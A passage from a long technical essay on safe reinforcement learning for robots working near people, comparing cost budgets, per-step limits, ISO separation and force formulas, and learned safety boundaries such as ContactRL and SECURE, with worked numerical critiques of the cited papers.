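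The division by γ is another way to see the effect of discounting. At γ = 0.99, an unspent budget grows by about 1 per cent per step, so a budget of 1 becomes 152 by step 500. That is more than enough to allow a two-second contact starting then, which has a cost of 63 when discounted from that step.

Wachi and colleagues argue that a limit on expected cost at each step is at least as general as a budget. Their Lemma 2 sets the limit at step t to the *expected* remaining budget, E_π[η_t], which depends on the policy π because a policy that incurs more cost early has less budget left later. However, their definition of the per-step problem uses limits that the designer fixes in advance.

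Fixed per-step limits cannot always replace a budget on total cost. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut at either or both of two steps, each shortcut has a cost of 1, and the undiscounted budget is 1. The budget allows a policy that takes only the first shortcut and a policy that takes only the second. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, but they then also allow a policy that takes both shortcuts, for a total cost of 2. Redefining the cost does not help, because per-step limits apply to each step separately while the budget depends on the sum.

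The lemma therefore fails as stated, and so does the theorem that rests on it. Adding the running total to the state repairs both, because the designer can then limit the total's expected value at the last step. The matching claim that almost-sure per-step limits can express almost-sure limits on the total needs the same addition, because each per-step limit depends on the total so far. Dividing a budget into fixed per-step limits gives a valid but more cautious problem. In the example, a limit of 0.5 at each step would exclude both policies that satisfy the budget.

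### How robots learn to meet a budget

Many algorithms solve a CMDP by turning the budget back into a penalty whose size they adjust as the robot learns. They look for

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − B).

Here λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which rises while the expected cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) explains why such methods often oscillate. Once the policy is within budget, the multiplier falls, the reward dominates again, and the next updates may push the policy back over budget.

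Their experiments also show that individual episodes can exceed the budget even when the mean cost is within it. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach goals at a cost of no more than 25 per episode. Over 500 test episodes, a standard Lagrangian method, SAC-Lag, had a mean cost of 21.3 and a standard deviation of 24.4. If every episode had stayed at or below 25, the standard deviation could not have exceeded 8.9, so some episodes must have gone over. Liu, Zhang and Cong's method, SAC-SGPC, lowered the mean to 12.6 and the standard deviation to 16.7, but those figures also imply that some episodes exceeded 25.

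The best-known alternative is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, designed to keep every policy close to its budget during training, not only the last one. At each update, CPO estimates the reward and cost of nearby policies from data that the current policy has collected. It then picks the best policy that meets the budget according to this estimate and differs from the current policy by no more than a set amount δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

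B + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how much following the new policy for one step, and the old one afterwards, can change the expected future cost in the worst state.

The bound is loose when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm also approximates the update. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that the resulting errors mean CPO must take extra steps to recover from violations, which does not always work well.

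A budget for each policy also does not determine the total harm the robot does during training. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) measures this total by *cost regret*, the sum of the expected constraint violations of all the policies used during training.

### When the budget is zero

A cost budget is nearly equivalent to all-time safety if the budget is zero and costs cannot be negative. The total cost must then average zero, which is possible only if, with probability one, the robot incurs no cost at any step when it starts from its usual distribution of initial states. Discounting doesn't change this, because any violation with a nonzero probability would raise the average above zero, even if heavily discounted.

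Both conditions are necessary. For example, if the designer used −h(x) as the cost, the robot could offset a collision by keeping extra distance at other times.

Multiplier methods have trouble with a zero budget. Their standard theory assumes a *strictly feasible* policy, one with an expected cost below the budget. Because costs cannot be negative, no such policy exists when the budget is zero, and the multiplier can rise during training but never fall. In some problems, no finite multiplier is large enough. Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, its reward is v, and its chance of hitting someone is v². Only v = 0 meets the zero budget. With a multiplier λ of at least 0.5, the best speed is 1/(2λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

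*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which a finite penalty is enough. The motion must be deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Failure must follow within some fixed number of steps N from every irrecoverable state, and the learning algorithm must find the exact optimum. If the penalty exceeds a critical size, every optimal policy then avoids failure from every state where this is possible, and it earns as much reward as any safe policy can. A larger penalty does no harm in theory.

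The critical penalty depends on how much reward the robot can collect before it fails, and on how heavily it discounts a failure N steps away. In the corridor, a robot that is going too fast to stop breaks the half-metre limit within about a second, or 50 steps, if the person stands still. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, a run ends at the first violation, and γ = 0.99. Massiani and colleagues' formula gives a critical penalty of at most about 68. If the robot could delay the violation for 500 steps, the formula would give about 15,000.

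The reward function also affects how large the penalty for failure must be. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. Any positive penalty was enough when the satellite earned reward only for coming to rest at its target position. It needed a penalty of 111 when it earned reward for being near the target at any speed, including speeds from which it could not recover.

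These results support a common practice but do not guarantee its safety. Most learning robots use neural networks to estimate future reward, and Massiani and colleagues point out that their analysis does not hold when the estimates are inexact. People also do not move deterministically.

Penalties work less well if the budget is above zero. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions: a safe one that earns nothing, and a risky one that earns a reward of 1 and then leads to failure. In their example, the best policy within the budget takes the risky action 10 per cent of the time. With a penalty below 10, the robot always takes the risky action, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, the two actions are equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the risky one. The best policy under a positive budget may also deliberately risk failure,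 which would be hard to justify when a person is involved.

### The case for budgets

Many researchers use budgets despite these weaknesses, partly because a budget is easier to specify than a penalty. For example, a designer may not know how large a penalty to assign to a scratch but still know how many scratches a day are acceptable. Achiam and colleagues argue that designers often find it more convenient to state a reward and some constraints than to build everything into the reward. OpenAI made the same argument in a 2019 post, quoted by Packt Hub, which says that with constraints "we pick outcomes" and leave the trade-offs to the algorithm.

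Budgets also require little knowledge of the robot's surroundings. CPO and Lagrangian methods can learn from samples of reward and cost without a model, and they work with neural networks. If the designer has a complete model and the number of states is finite, they can find an optimal policy by solving a linear program.

Strict safety limits require more prior knowledge. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires safety at every step of learning, including the first episode. Its algorithm must be given at least one safe way to behave, as well as which states could follow each action, though not how likely they are. Without a known safe way to behave, the robot could not avoid unsafe states in its first episode. No algorithm could meet this requirement in a world where every state is eventually reachable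 from every other, whatever the robot does.

Noise is perhaps the strongest reason to accept a budget. Engineers often model disturbances with a normal distribution, which gives even a very large shove a small but nonzero probability. Every policy then has some chance of a violation, so none can meet the almost-sure limits. A policy can still meet a budget, and a budget distinguishes a policy that fails once a year from one that fails once an hour. Massiani and colleagues, who otherwise argue for strict safety, recommend limiting risk when disturbances prevent the robot from staying within any set.

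A chance constraint also handles noise, but only over a stated period. Suppose the probability of a violation is one in a million at each step, independently of the other steps. At 180,000 steps per hour, the chance of at least one violation is about 16 per cent in an hour and 99 per cent in a day. Over an unlimited time it is 100 per cent, so no lower limit can be met. The same policy's discounted expected cost at γ = 0.99 is only 0.0001, so a discounted budget can still be met, partly because discounting gives almost no weight to most of the future.

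Benchmarks have reinforced the use of budgets. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration and introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments in which robots learn under cost limits. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) presented the environments as a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid serious mistakes while they learn.

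Ray and colleagues write that robots should never injure people while exploring, but a positive cost budget cannot express that requirement. The experiments by Liu, Zhang and Cong use Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to the benchmark, with a default cost limit of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. If each unit of cost were a 0.02-second step of contact with a person, this limit would allow half a second of contact in a 20-second episode. The limit is useful for comparing algorithms, but a high score under it is little evidence that a robot is safe around people.

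### Which harms suit a budget?

A budget suits harms that are small at each step and add up over time. Wear on the robot's joints is one example, because an engineer can repair it and cares mainly about the total. Other examples are energy use, delays to other people in a corridor, and mild annoyance when a robot passes closer than someone would like.

Some bodily harms also accumulate, such as those from noise or from repeatedly reaching for parts that a robot hands over. But a limit on the *expected* total suits these harms poorly because it averages over people. Under the pinning policy, one person in a hundred bears all of the contact, and the other ninety-nine gain nothing that offsets it. The fifth limit in the table, which bounds each person's total almost surely, fits these harms better.

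A budget does not suit harm that a single step can cause and later good behaviour cannot undo, such as a crushed hand or a broken bone. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. Averaging over time does not work here because one early release breaks the glass. Such harms need a limit at every step. If noise makes that impossible, a chance constraint that allows a small probability of violation over a stated period at least makes the remaining risk explicit.

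A designer could try to keep a single budget by weighting harms by severity, for instance by assigning a death a cost of one million. A budget of 1 per episode would then allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of a death in each episode. With 20-second episodes, about 230 robots working around the clock complete a million episodes a day, so the budget would allow one expected death a day.

Many robots can cause both kinds of harm, and a designer can use both kinds of limit. Zhou and colleagues recommend a budget for excessive joint motion and repeated minor violations, and a limit at each step for severe violations and hazardous finger and arm positions.

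## Which states are unsafe when robots and people share space?

So far, the limit that must hold at every step has been a minimum gap between robot and person, and in the braking examples the person stood still. If the person also moves, the robot cannot guarantee that gap by braking. Engineers then use other limits, such as a minimum separation that grows with speed, a cap on the robot's kinetic energy when it touches someone, or a cap on the contact force.

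### When the person moves too

The corridor robot again brakes from 2 m/s at 2 m/s², but the person now walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. During the one second that the robot needs to stop, it covers 1.0 m and the person covers 1.6 m. To leave half a metre between them when the robot comes to rest, the gap at the start of braking must be at least

0.5 + 1.0 + 1.6 = 3.1 m.

With a stationary person, 1.5 m was enough.

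If the robot and person start 3.1 m apart and the person keeps walking after the robot has stopped, the gap immediately falls below half a metre, and the person touches the robot 0.31 seconds later. A longer starting gap delays this but does not prevent it, because a stopped robot cannot slow down any further. So no braking policy makes the set "at least half a metre apart" forward invariant. If the person may keep walking indefinitely, the largest controlled-invariant set inside this set is empty.

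A robot could also back away, but only while it has free space behind it and can reverse as fast as the person walks. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives a ceiling-mounted arm this option. The barrier function is the smallest distance between the arm and the person predicted during an emergency stop, minus a margin of 0.25 m. In a test with a live person, the function fell below zero when the person moved quickly towards the arm. At some of these moments the arm was already retreating, but at others it was still moving towards the person because its acceleration limits kept it from reversing in time. The paper concludes that the method "mathematically guarantees safety", but in this test the specified set was not forward invariant.

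### Stopped by the time of contact

The usual remedy is to let the person touch the robot, but require the robot to be at rest or moving too gently to cause harm when they do.

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) build on a safety filter that, as in model predictive shielding, checks each piece of the intended motion followed by an emergency stop. The filter computes everywhere the person's body could be before the stop is complete, and approves this plan only if the robot's kinetic energy would be harmless in any collision. Otherwise the robot continues with the last approved plan, which also ends in a stop. A robot that starts at rest therefore stays safe from then on. Thumm and colleagues use a stricter version, which allows no contact until the robot has stopped.

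Unlike the fixed half-metre, this requirement does have a controlled-invariant set. For the corridor robot, define

h_stop(x) = d − v²/4 − 0.8v.

The second term is the robot's stopping distance, and the third is how far the person walks while the robot brakes. Under full braking, with the person approaching at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks at v + 1.6 metres per second. The sum of these two terms shrinks at the same rate, so h_stop stays constant. When the robot is at rest, h_stop equals the gap, which cannot be negative. A robot that starts with h_stop ≥ 0 can therefore always avoid touching the person while it is moving. At 2 m/s it needs a gap of 2.6 m, or 3.1 m if the designer wants half a metre left when it stops.

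The function also forbids the robot from moving again during contact, since a gap of zero allows only a speed of zero. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen without this rule. A self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its planner had it pull over instead of staying where it was.

The guarantee depends on the person's assumed speed. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards, sets 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At the higher speed, the corridor robot needs a distance of 3.0 m instead of 2.6 m. The guarantee does not cover a person who runs at the robot.

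The robot's stopping time can be uncertain too. According to the same paper, a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. If that policy is learned, retraining can change the stopping time and therefore the boundary of the safe set.

### The separation formula in the safety standards

Safety standards for industrial robots include both versions of the restated requirement. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows down or stops early enough that, as the US standards institute NIST puts it, no contact occurs between a moving robot and the operator. *Power and force limiting* permits contact with a moving robot but limits the force of that contact.

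A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set out the details in 2016. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), moved most of its requirements into the new edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers robot applications and the cells they run in. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be shown to be collaborative. For example, an arm that is acceptable when it carries a sponge may be unacceptable when it carries a knife.

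The two methods differ slightly in status. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The formulas for separation are now in a binding annex, while the force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body are in an informative one. However, the main text refers to those limits and requires engineers to measure contact forces.

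Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the separation formula from the 2016 specification:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_p is the *protective separation distance*. If the gap is smaller than S_p, the robot is too close for its current speed. The table applies the formula to the corridor robot at 2 m/s. The 0.15-second reaction time comes from Parma and colleagues' arm. The last three values come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026).

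| Term | What it covers | Corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.84 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.30 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking | 1.00 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before detection | 0.08 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.02 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.02 m |
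| S_p | Total | 3.26 m |

The total exceeds the earlier 3.1 m even though it leaves no half-metre gap at the end. Without that gap, the earlier distance was 2.6 m. Most of the increase from 2.6 m comes from the reaction time, during which the robot and person together cover 0.54 m.

An engineer can also turn the formula around and ask how fast the robot may move at a given gap S. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the answer as

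v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s T_r)² − 2a_s(C − S)) − a_s T_r − v_h,

where v_h is the person's speed, a_s the braking rate, T_r the reaction time and C a fixed margin. With instant reactions and a margin of half a metre, the corridor robot may drive at 2 m/s when the gap is 3.1 m, at 0.96 m/s when it is 1.5 m, and not at all at 0.5 m.

The required distance depends heavily on v_h, the assumed human speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a top speed of 0.8 m/s, half the usual figure, because its workspace is small. With a combined reaction and stopping time of 0.23 seconds, the lower speed alone shortens the required distance by 18 cm. Assuming a high speed makes a robot very slow. Parma and colleagues compared their methods with a standard controller that always assumes a person is approaching at 1.6 m/s. In a 15,000-second simulation of a pick-and-place task, the standard controller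 completed 41 laps and their preferred method completed 789. The preferred method used measurements of the person's actual motion, but it was also free to swerve from its path.

ISO 10218-2 does not cover many of the robots discussed here. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public, and it leaves out healthcare, household robots and service robots that the public can access. The designer of a delivery robot for hospital corridors can use the formula, but cannot claim compliance with the standard on that basis.

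### Limits on energy and force

Some tasks, such as taking a screw from someone's palm or helping a patient dress, require the robot to touch a person. The safe set for these tasks has to include states with gentle contact and exclude those with harmful contact.

The standards distinguish two kinds. In *transient* contact, the robot strikes a body part that can recoil. In *quasi-static* contact, the body part is trapped, for example between a gripper and a table. For an impact, ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring of stiffness k. A spring that absorbs energy E pushes back with a peak force of

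F = √(2Ek).

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that if a body part can tolerate a force f_max, the energy limit is E_max = f_max²/(2k), where k is the stiffness of the spring that models the body part. The specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which all the kinetic energy of the relative motion goes into the spring.

The corresponding speed limit depends on the masses of the robot, m_r, and the body part, m_h:

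v_max = (f_max/√k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h).

A robot has to move more slowly if it is heavier or if it might strike a trapped hand, which behaves as if it were infinitely heavy. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies the model to the hand, with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and a limit of 280 N for the first half-second. The resulting speed limits for two common industrial arms are 0.26 m/s for the UR10e and 0.32 m/s for the KUKA iiwa. By the formula above, the hand can absorb about 0.52 joules, roughly the energy of a 100-gram apple dropped from half a metre.

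### ContactRL: learning to touch gently

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot arm to pick small objects from a person's open palm. The paper sets a 50 N limit on the force the robot may exert on the hand, well below the 280 N mentioned above, to avoid discomfort as well as injury.

The robot learned in simulation, with a flat plate of 0.5 kg as the hand. Its reward gave it 500 points for reaching the object, added or subtracted points according to the force of the contact, subtracted points for jerky movements, and encouraged large steps at first and smaller ones near the hand. The force term simplifies to 50 − F for a contact of F newtons, and the final version doubled it. Ignoring the smaller terms for jerkiness and step size, a robot that reached the object with a single step of contact would lose more points than it gained only if it pressed with more than 300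 N. The reward therefore encourages gentle contact but does not enforce the limit.

A version of ContactRL trained only to reach the object exceeded 50 N in 52 per cent of simulated episodes. Adding the force term reduced this to 13 per cent, and the full reward reduced it to 0.2 per cent. Mulkana and colleagues also trained robots with CPO and SAC-Lag, the budget-based algorithms described earlier. Over 1,000 episodes, ContactRL succeeded about 87 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for CPO and 56 per cent for SAC-Lag. SAC-Lag had the same violation rate as ContactRL, so ContactRL improved on it only in task success.

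For the real robot, the team added a safety filter based on a control barrier function. Its safe set limits the kinetic energy of the gripper:

h(x) = E_max − ½m‖v‖² ≥ 0, with E_max = 0.30 J and m = 0.93 kg.

Limiting the robot's kinetic energy to E_max caps its speed at √(2E_max/m), about 0.80 m/s. When the learned policy outputs a higher speed, the filter reduces the speed and keeps the direction. The set is easy to keep invariant because it depends only on the robot's own speed. A person can push the robot out of it only by shoving the arm, whereas a person can always violate a distance limit by walking toward the robot. However, the set doesn't account for the speed of the person's hand, and the force of an impact depends on the relative speed of the robot and the hand.

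Twelve people took part in the real test. Each handed over five objects in two positions, repeating each combination three times, for 360 trials in total. The normal force on the palm stayed below 10 N in all trials and below 7 N in 95 per cent of them. With no failure in 360 trials, the true rate of forces above 10 N could still be as high as 0.8 per cent, or higher if trials by the same person resemble each other. The degrees of freedom in the statistical analysis fit eight participants, not twelve, which leaves some doubt about the sample. The participants were also told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot complete the grasp.

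### Does an energy limit bound the force?

Mulkana and colleagues argue that limiting energy implicitly keeps contact force below 50 N, because the force scales with the rate at which momentum changes. But an energy limit bounds only the momentum, not that rate. At the speed limit, the gripper has a momentum of 0.75 kg·m/s, which a constant force of 50 N would take 15 milliseconds to stop. A trapped hand with the stiffness given in the 2016 specification would stop the gripper in about 5.5 milliseconds, so the force would be much higher.

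The table lists peak forces from the spring model for the full 0.30 J at several stiffnesses. The last column gives the speed at which a 0.93 kg mass would produce a peak force of 50 N.

| Stiffness of the contact | Peak force at 0.30 J | Speed that gives 50 N |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 N/m | 24 N | 1.64 m/s |
| 4,170 N/m | 50 N | 0.80 m/s |
| 10,000 N/m | 77 N | 0.52 m/s |
| 75,000 N/m (hand, ISO/TS 15066) | 212 N | 0.19 m/s |

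The filter guarantees its own limit only if the contact is about eighteen times softer than the hand in the specification. This conclusion holds even if the hand is free to recoil, because the peak force is still about 125 N with the 0.5 kg from the simulation. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) cautions that a single spring is a simplified model of the body, so these figures are estimates. But any model in which stiffness varies will have the same problem, because the same energy produces more force over a shorter distance.

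The low forces in the real trials are therefore evidence for the learned policy, not for the energy limit. In the spring model, a peak of 10 N corresponds to contact at roughly 4 to 6 cm/s, far below the 80 cm/s that the filter allows. The forces were low because the robot had learned to slow down near the hand. If the policy failed and the robot reached the hand at 80 cm/s, the filter would not intervene.

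The force also depends on the robot's effective mass, which ISO/TS 15066 allows engineers to estimate as its payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 8 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 4 kg. At 0.80 m/s, it has 1.3 J of kinetic energy and would exert a peak force of about 440 N on a trapped hand, which exceeds even the 280 N limit.

The energy set does not rule out trapping. A gripper that presses a hand against a table and no longer moves has zero kinetic energy, so it lies deep inside the set however hard its motors push. This can happen with an arm under position control, as in ContactRL. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that commanding a robot to move to a point beyond a stiff surface produces large forces. A robot that might trap someone needs a separate limit on how hard it can push.

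Even a correct limit on force may not prevent injury, because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 10 N/cm² when spread over 5 cm² of palm, but 1,000 N/cm² when concentrated on 0.05 cm² at the tip of a screw. The standards therefore list pressure limits next to force limits, and *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that the permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) found no ISO standard with force limits for sharp contacts. Mulkana and colleagues, whose participants handed over screws, acknowledge that comfort also depends on contact area, duration and impulse.

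Zhang and colleagues suggest specifying contact safety as limits on the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force added up over time). These quantities are closer to what hurts people, but they are harder to keep within an invariant set because the equations of motion change abruptly when contact begins or a surface starts to slip, and one smooth barrier function often does not remain valid across the change. A designer who prefers a simple speed limit can derive one from the stiffest body part, the smallest contact area and the heaviest effective mass that the task allows. For the hand as modeled in the specification and a limit of 50 N, even the light gripper would have to approach at no more than 0.19 m/s.

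## Who decides where the safe set ends?

A proof of forward invariance shows that the robot stays in the set its designer specified, but not that this set excludes everything that could hurt someone.

Suppose a robot arm brings coffee to a person working at a desk. The designer requires only that the arm stay at least 0.2 m from the person. The arm meets this limit at every time step, but it tilts the cup above the person's hand and hot coffee pours out. The spill does not violate the limit, because h measures only distance.

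The designer could add a second function that falls below zero when the cup tilts by more than 20 degrees. This requires including the tilt in the joint state. The arm could still spill coffee by jerking a level cup, because each added function covers only a hazard that someone has thought of.

Let S be the specified safe set and S* the set of states that the people affected would accept. Keeping the robot in S protects them only if S lies entirely inside S*. If S includes states outside S*, the robot can do harm without violating its constraint, while leaving acceptable states out of S prevents the robot from doing things that nobody minds.

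### Injury, rules and comfort

What people would accept from a robot depends on more than injury. *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, a set of lecture slides by Linard from the Swedish university KTH, distinguishes three kinds of safety. *Objective* safety is the record of what happens, such as the number of accidents. *Normative* safety means following standards and good practice. *Perceived* safety is a person's sense of the risk. Fitting a new collision sensor, for example, is a normative measure. To find out whether it worked, an engineer has to count accidents and study how people respond.

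Social rules add limits that would not show up in accident records. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, ask whether an automated car should cut into a queue to reach its goal sooner. Most of the people waiting would object even if the car touched no one.

Perceived safety is harder to measure than distance. Researchers use reaction times and behaviour as well as questionnaires, because what people say about a robot does not always match how they act around it. One practical method is to measure how close people choose to stand to a robot and make the robot keep that distance. According to Linard, this distance varies with the robot's appearance, its task and whether it is physically present, so a figure measured with one robot may not suit another. People can also trust a machine too much and feel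 safe when they are in danger, so a comfort limit cannot replace a physical one.

Someone has to turn these concerns into a function h. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) lists four sources for it: explicit rules that apply to everyone, common sense that a model learns from its training data, direct feedback from one person (about an allergy, for instance), and needs that a system infers from one person's behaviour. The half-metre rule in the corridor is an explicit rule, and the methods below draw on the other three sources.

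### SECURE: learning a boundary from demonstrations

*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SECURE, a method that lets people with no training in robotics show a robot their own safety limits.

A person first teaches the robot the task by guiding its arm by hand, then shows it which states are safe and which are "near-dangerous". The robot must pass through a near-dangerous state before it reaches a dangerous one, so nobody has to demonstrate an injury. For example, a person can move their own arm around the stationary robot and indicate when they feel too close to it.

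A neural network h_ω, with adjustable parameters ω, then learns to separate the two groups. Training minimises

L(ω) = Σ max(−h_ω(x), 0) + Σ max(h_ω(x), 0),

where the first sum covers the safe states and the second the near-dangerous ones. A safe state adds to the loss only if h_ω is negative there, and a near-dangerous state only if h_ω is positive.

While the robot works, a safety filter samples a batch of actions from its policy. It keeps those that satisfy

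[h_ω(x′) − h_ω(x)] / Δt + α(h_ω(x)) ≥ 0,

where x′ is the predicted next state and Δt is the length of a time step. This is the control barrier condition from earlier with the learned function in place of a designed one. If enough of the sampled actions pass, the filter averages them, so that the result still serves the task. If the average itself fails the test, the filter uses the passing action closest to it. If too few actions pass, the filter samples again with a wider spread, mainly along the directions in which it found unsafe actions.

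A function that equals zero everywhere also has a training loss of zero, even though it would satisfy the barrier condition for every action. More importantly, the loss only trains h_ω to separate states into two groups. It does not require each state with h_ω ≥ 0 to have an action that satisfies the condition, so the learned set may not be controlled-invariant. Demonstrations of limits around a stationary arm also give no information about speed, which the corridor robot's safe set had to account for.

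Yang and colleagues tested the learned function on a simulated robot for which they knew a correct barrier function. After training on 1,600 labelled states, the network correctly classified 98.1 per cent of safe states and 95.9 per cent of unsafe states, so it labelled about one unsafe state in 24 as safe. They also compared SECURE with AIRL, a method that learns from demonstrations without a barrier. In a simulated task with 16 moving cars, SECURE reduced the rate of dangerous cases from 75.4 to 4.2 per cent. When a real robot cut food next to a person's arm, it touched the arm in all ten trials with AIRL and in none with SECURE. With only ten trials, the true contact rate for SECURE could still be as high as 26 per cent.

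### The coffee study

Twelve people then used SECURE to teach a robot to serve coffee. Each demonstrated the task five times. The researchers replayed the demonstrations, paused the robot at four points, and asked the participant to show safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. Each person's session took less than an hour and produced 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states.

In a second session, each participant reached for books while the robot placed the coffee nearby. The study compared four versions of SECURE, in which the policy and the barrier function each learned from either the individual participant's data or everyone's. Each person rated three runs of every version. The table gives the mean ratings.

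| Policy learned from | Barrier learned from | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own data | Everyone's data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's data | Everyone's data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

A personal barrier received the highest ratings when the policy was learned from everyone's data, and the lowest when it was learned from the participant's own data. The safety ratings have standard errors of about 2 to 3 points, and Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for either kind of barrier. But the comments suggest that personal limits matter. One participant said a personal barrier matched their comfort zone exactly, while another found the shared one "overly safe".

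All four versions used the filter, so the study cannot show whether the filter made people feel safer. Both safety scores are participants' opinions, not measurements of distance or spilled coffee. The paper offers "empirical safety assurances rather than absolute safety guarantees".

### An earlier version without a filter

SECURE grew out of a method called CBFIRL, from Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations and trains a policy to maximise it. CBFIRL learns its barrier function with the same loss as SECURE, but uses it only during training. It minimises

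policy loss + w × (shortfall in the barrier condition),

where w is a fixed weight. This is a penalty, so the policy can accept some danger in exchange for better imitation of the demonstrations.

The penalty reduced collisions but left many. In a simulated car race, the collision rate fell from 0.58 to 0.49 with eight obstacles and from 1.00 to 0.80 with sixteen. For a simulated drone, it fell from 0.61 to 0.31. Yang and colleagues attributed the remaining collisions to the balance between safety and reaching the goal, and suggested a filter as the next step. People also had no say in CBFIRL's boundary, because a program generated the dangerous states by picking those closer to an obstacle than a set threshold.

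### Boundaries learned from images

Some failures are easy to see but hard to write as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) studies a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A conventional joint state would need the position of every sweet, which the cameras cannot see.

They instead used a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state* z, and predicts how each action will change it. People labelled images in which sweets had spilled, and a classifier ℓ(z) learned to be negative for those images and positive for the rest. The method then computes the reachability value from earlier, with ℓ in place of h:

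V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }.

The value V of a state is the lower of its present margin and the best value the robot can reach at the next step. In a simulation where the robot was allowed to push two blocks but not topple them, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Across 50 simulated runs, the robot toppled a block in 36 per cent without a filter and 20 per cent with the latent filter. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter based on a constrained Markov decision process, which blocks actions with an estimated risk above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, blocks fell in 28 per cent of runs. With a threshold of 0.05, they fell in 22 per cent, but the robot failed to finish the task in another 70 per cent. On the real robot, the latent filter reduced the number of runs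 with a spill by 63.6 per cent. With 15 runs per condition, that corresponds to a drop from 11 to 4.

The researchers add a discount factor γ to make V learnable, but a positive V then no longer guarantees safety for all time. Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure N steps away and −1 from then on. The discounted value is 1 − 2γ^N. With γ = 0.99, it is positive if the failure is at least 69 steps away, so the filter would treat the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. The real robot's filter ran 15 times per second, so 69 steps would take less than five seconds.

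The boundary also depends on the world model's training data. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a crash, which made the car too cautious. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a filter can also be too optimistic and miss even known kinds of failure, because a world model can predict false outcomes in unfamiliar situations.

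### Boundaries set by instructions

A classifier trained for one kind of failure does not help a homeowner who cares about a different kind. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user supply an image of what the robot should avoid. The filter then treats latent states as failures if their similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold.

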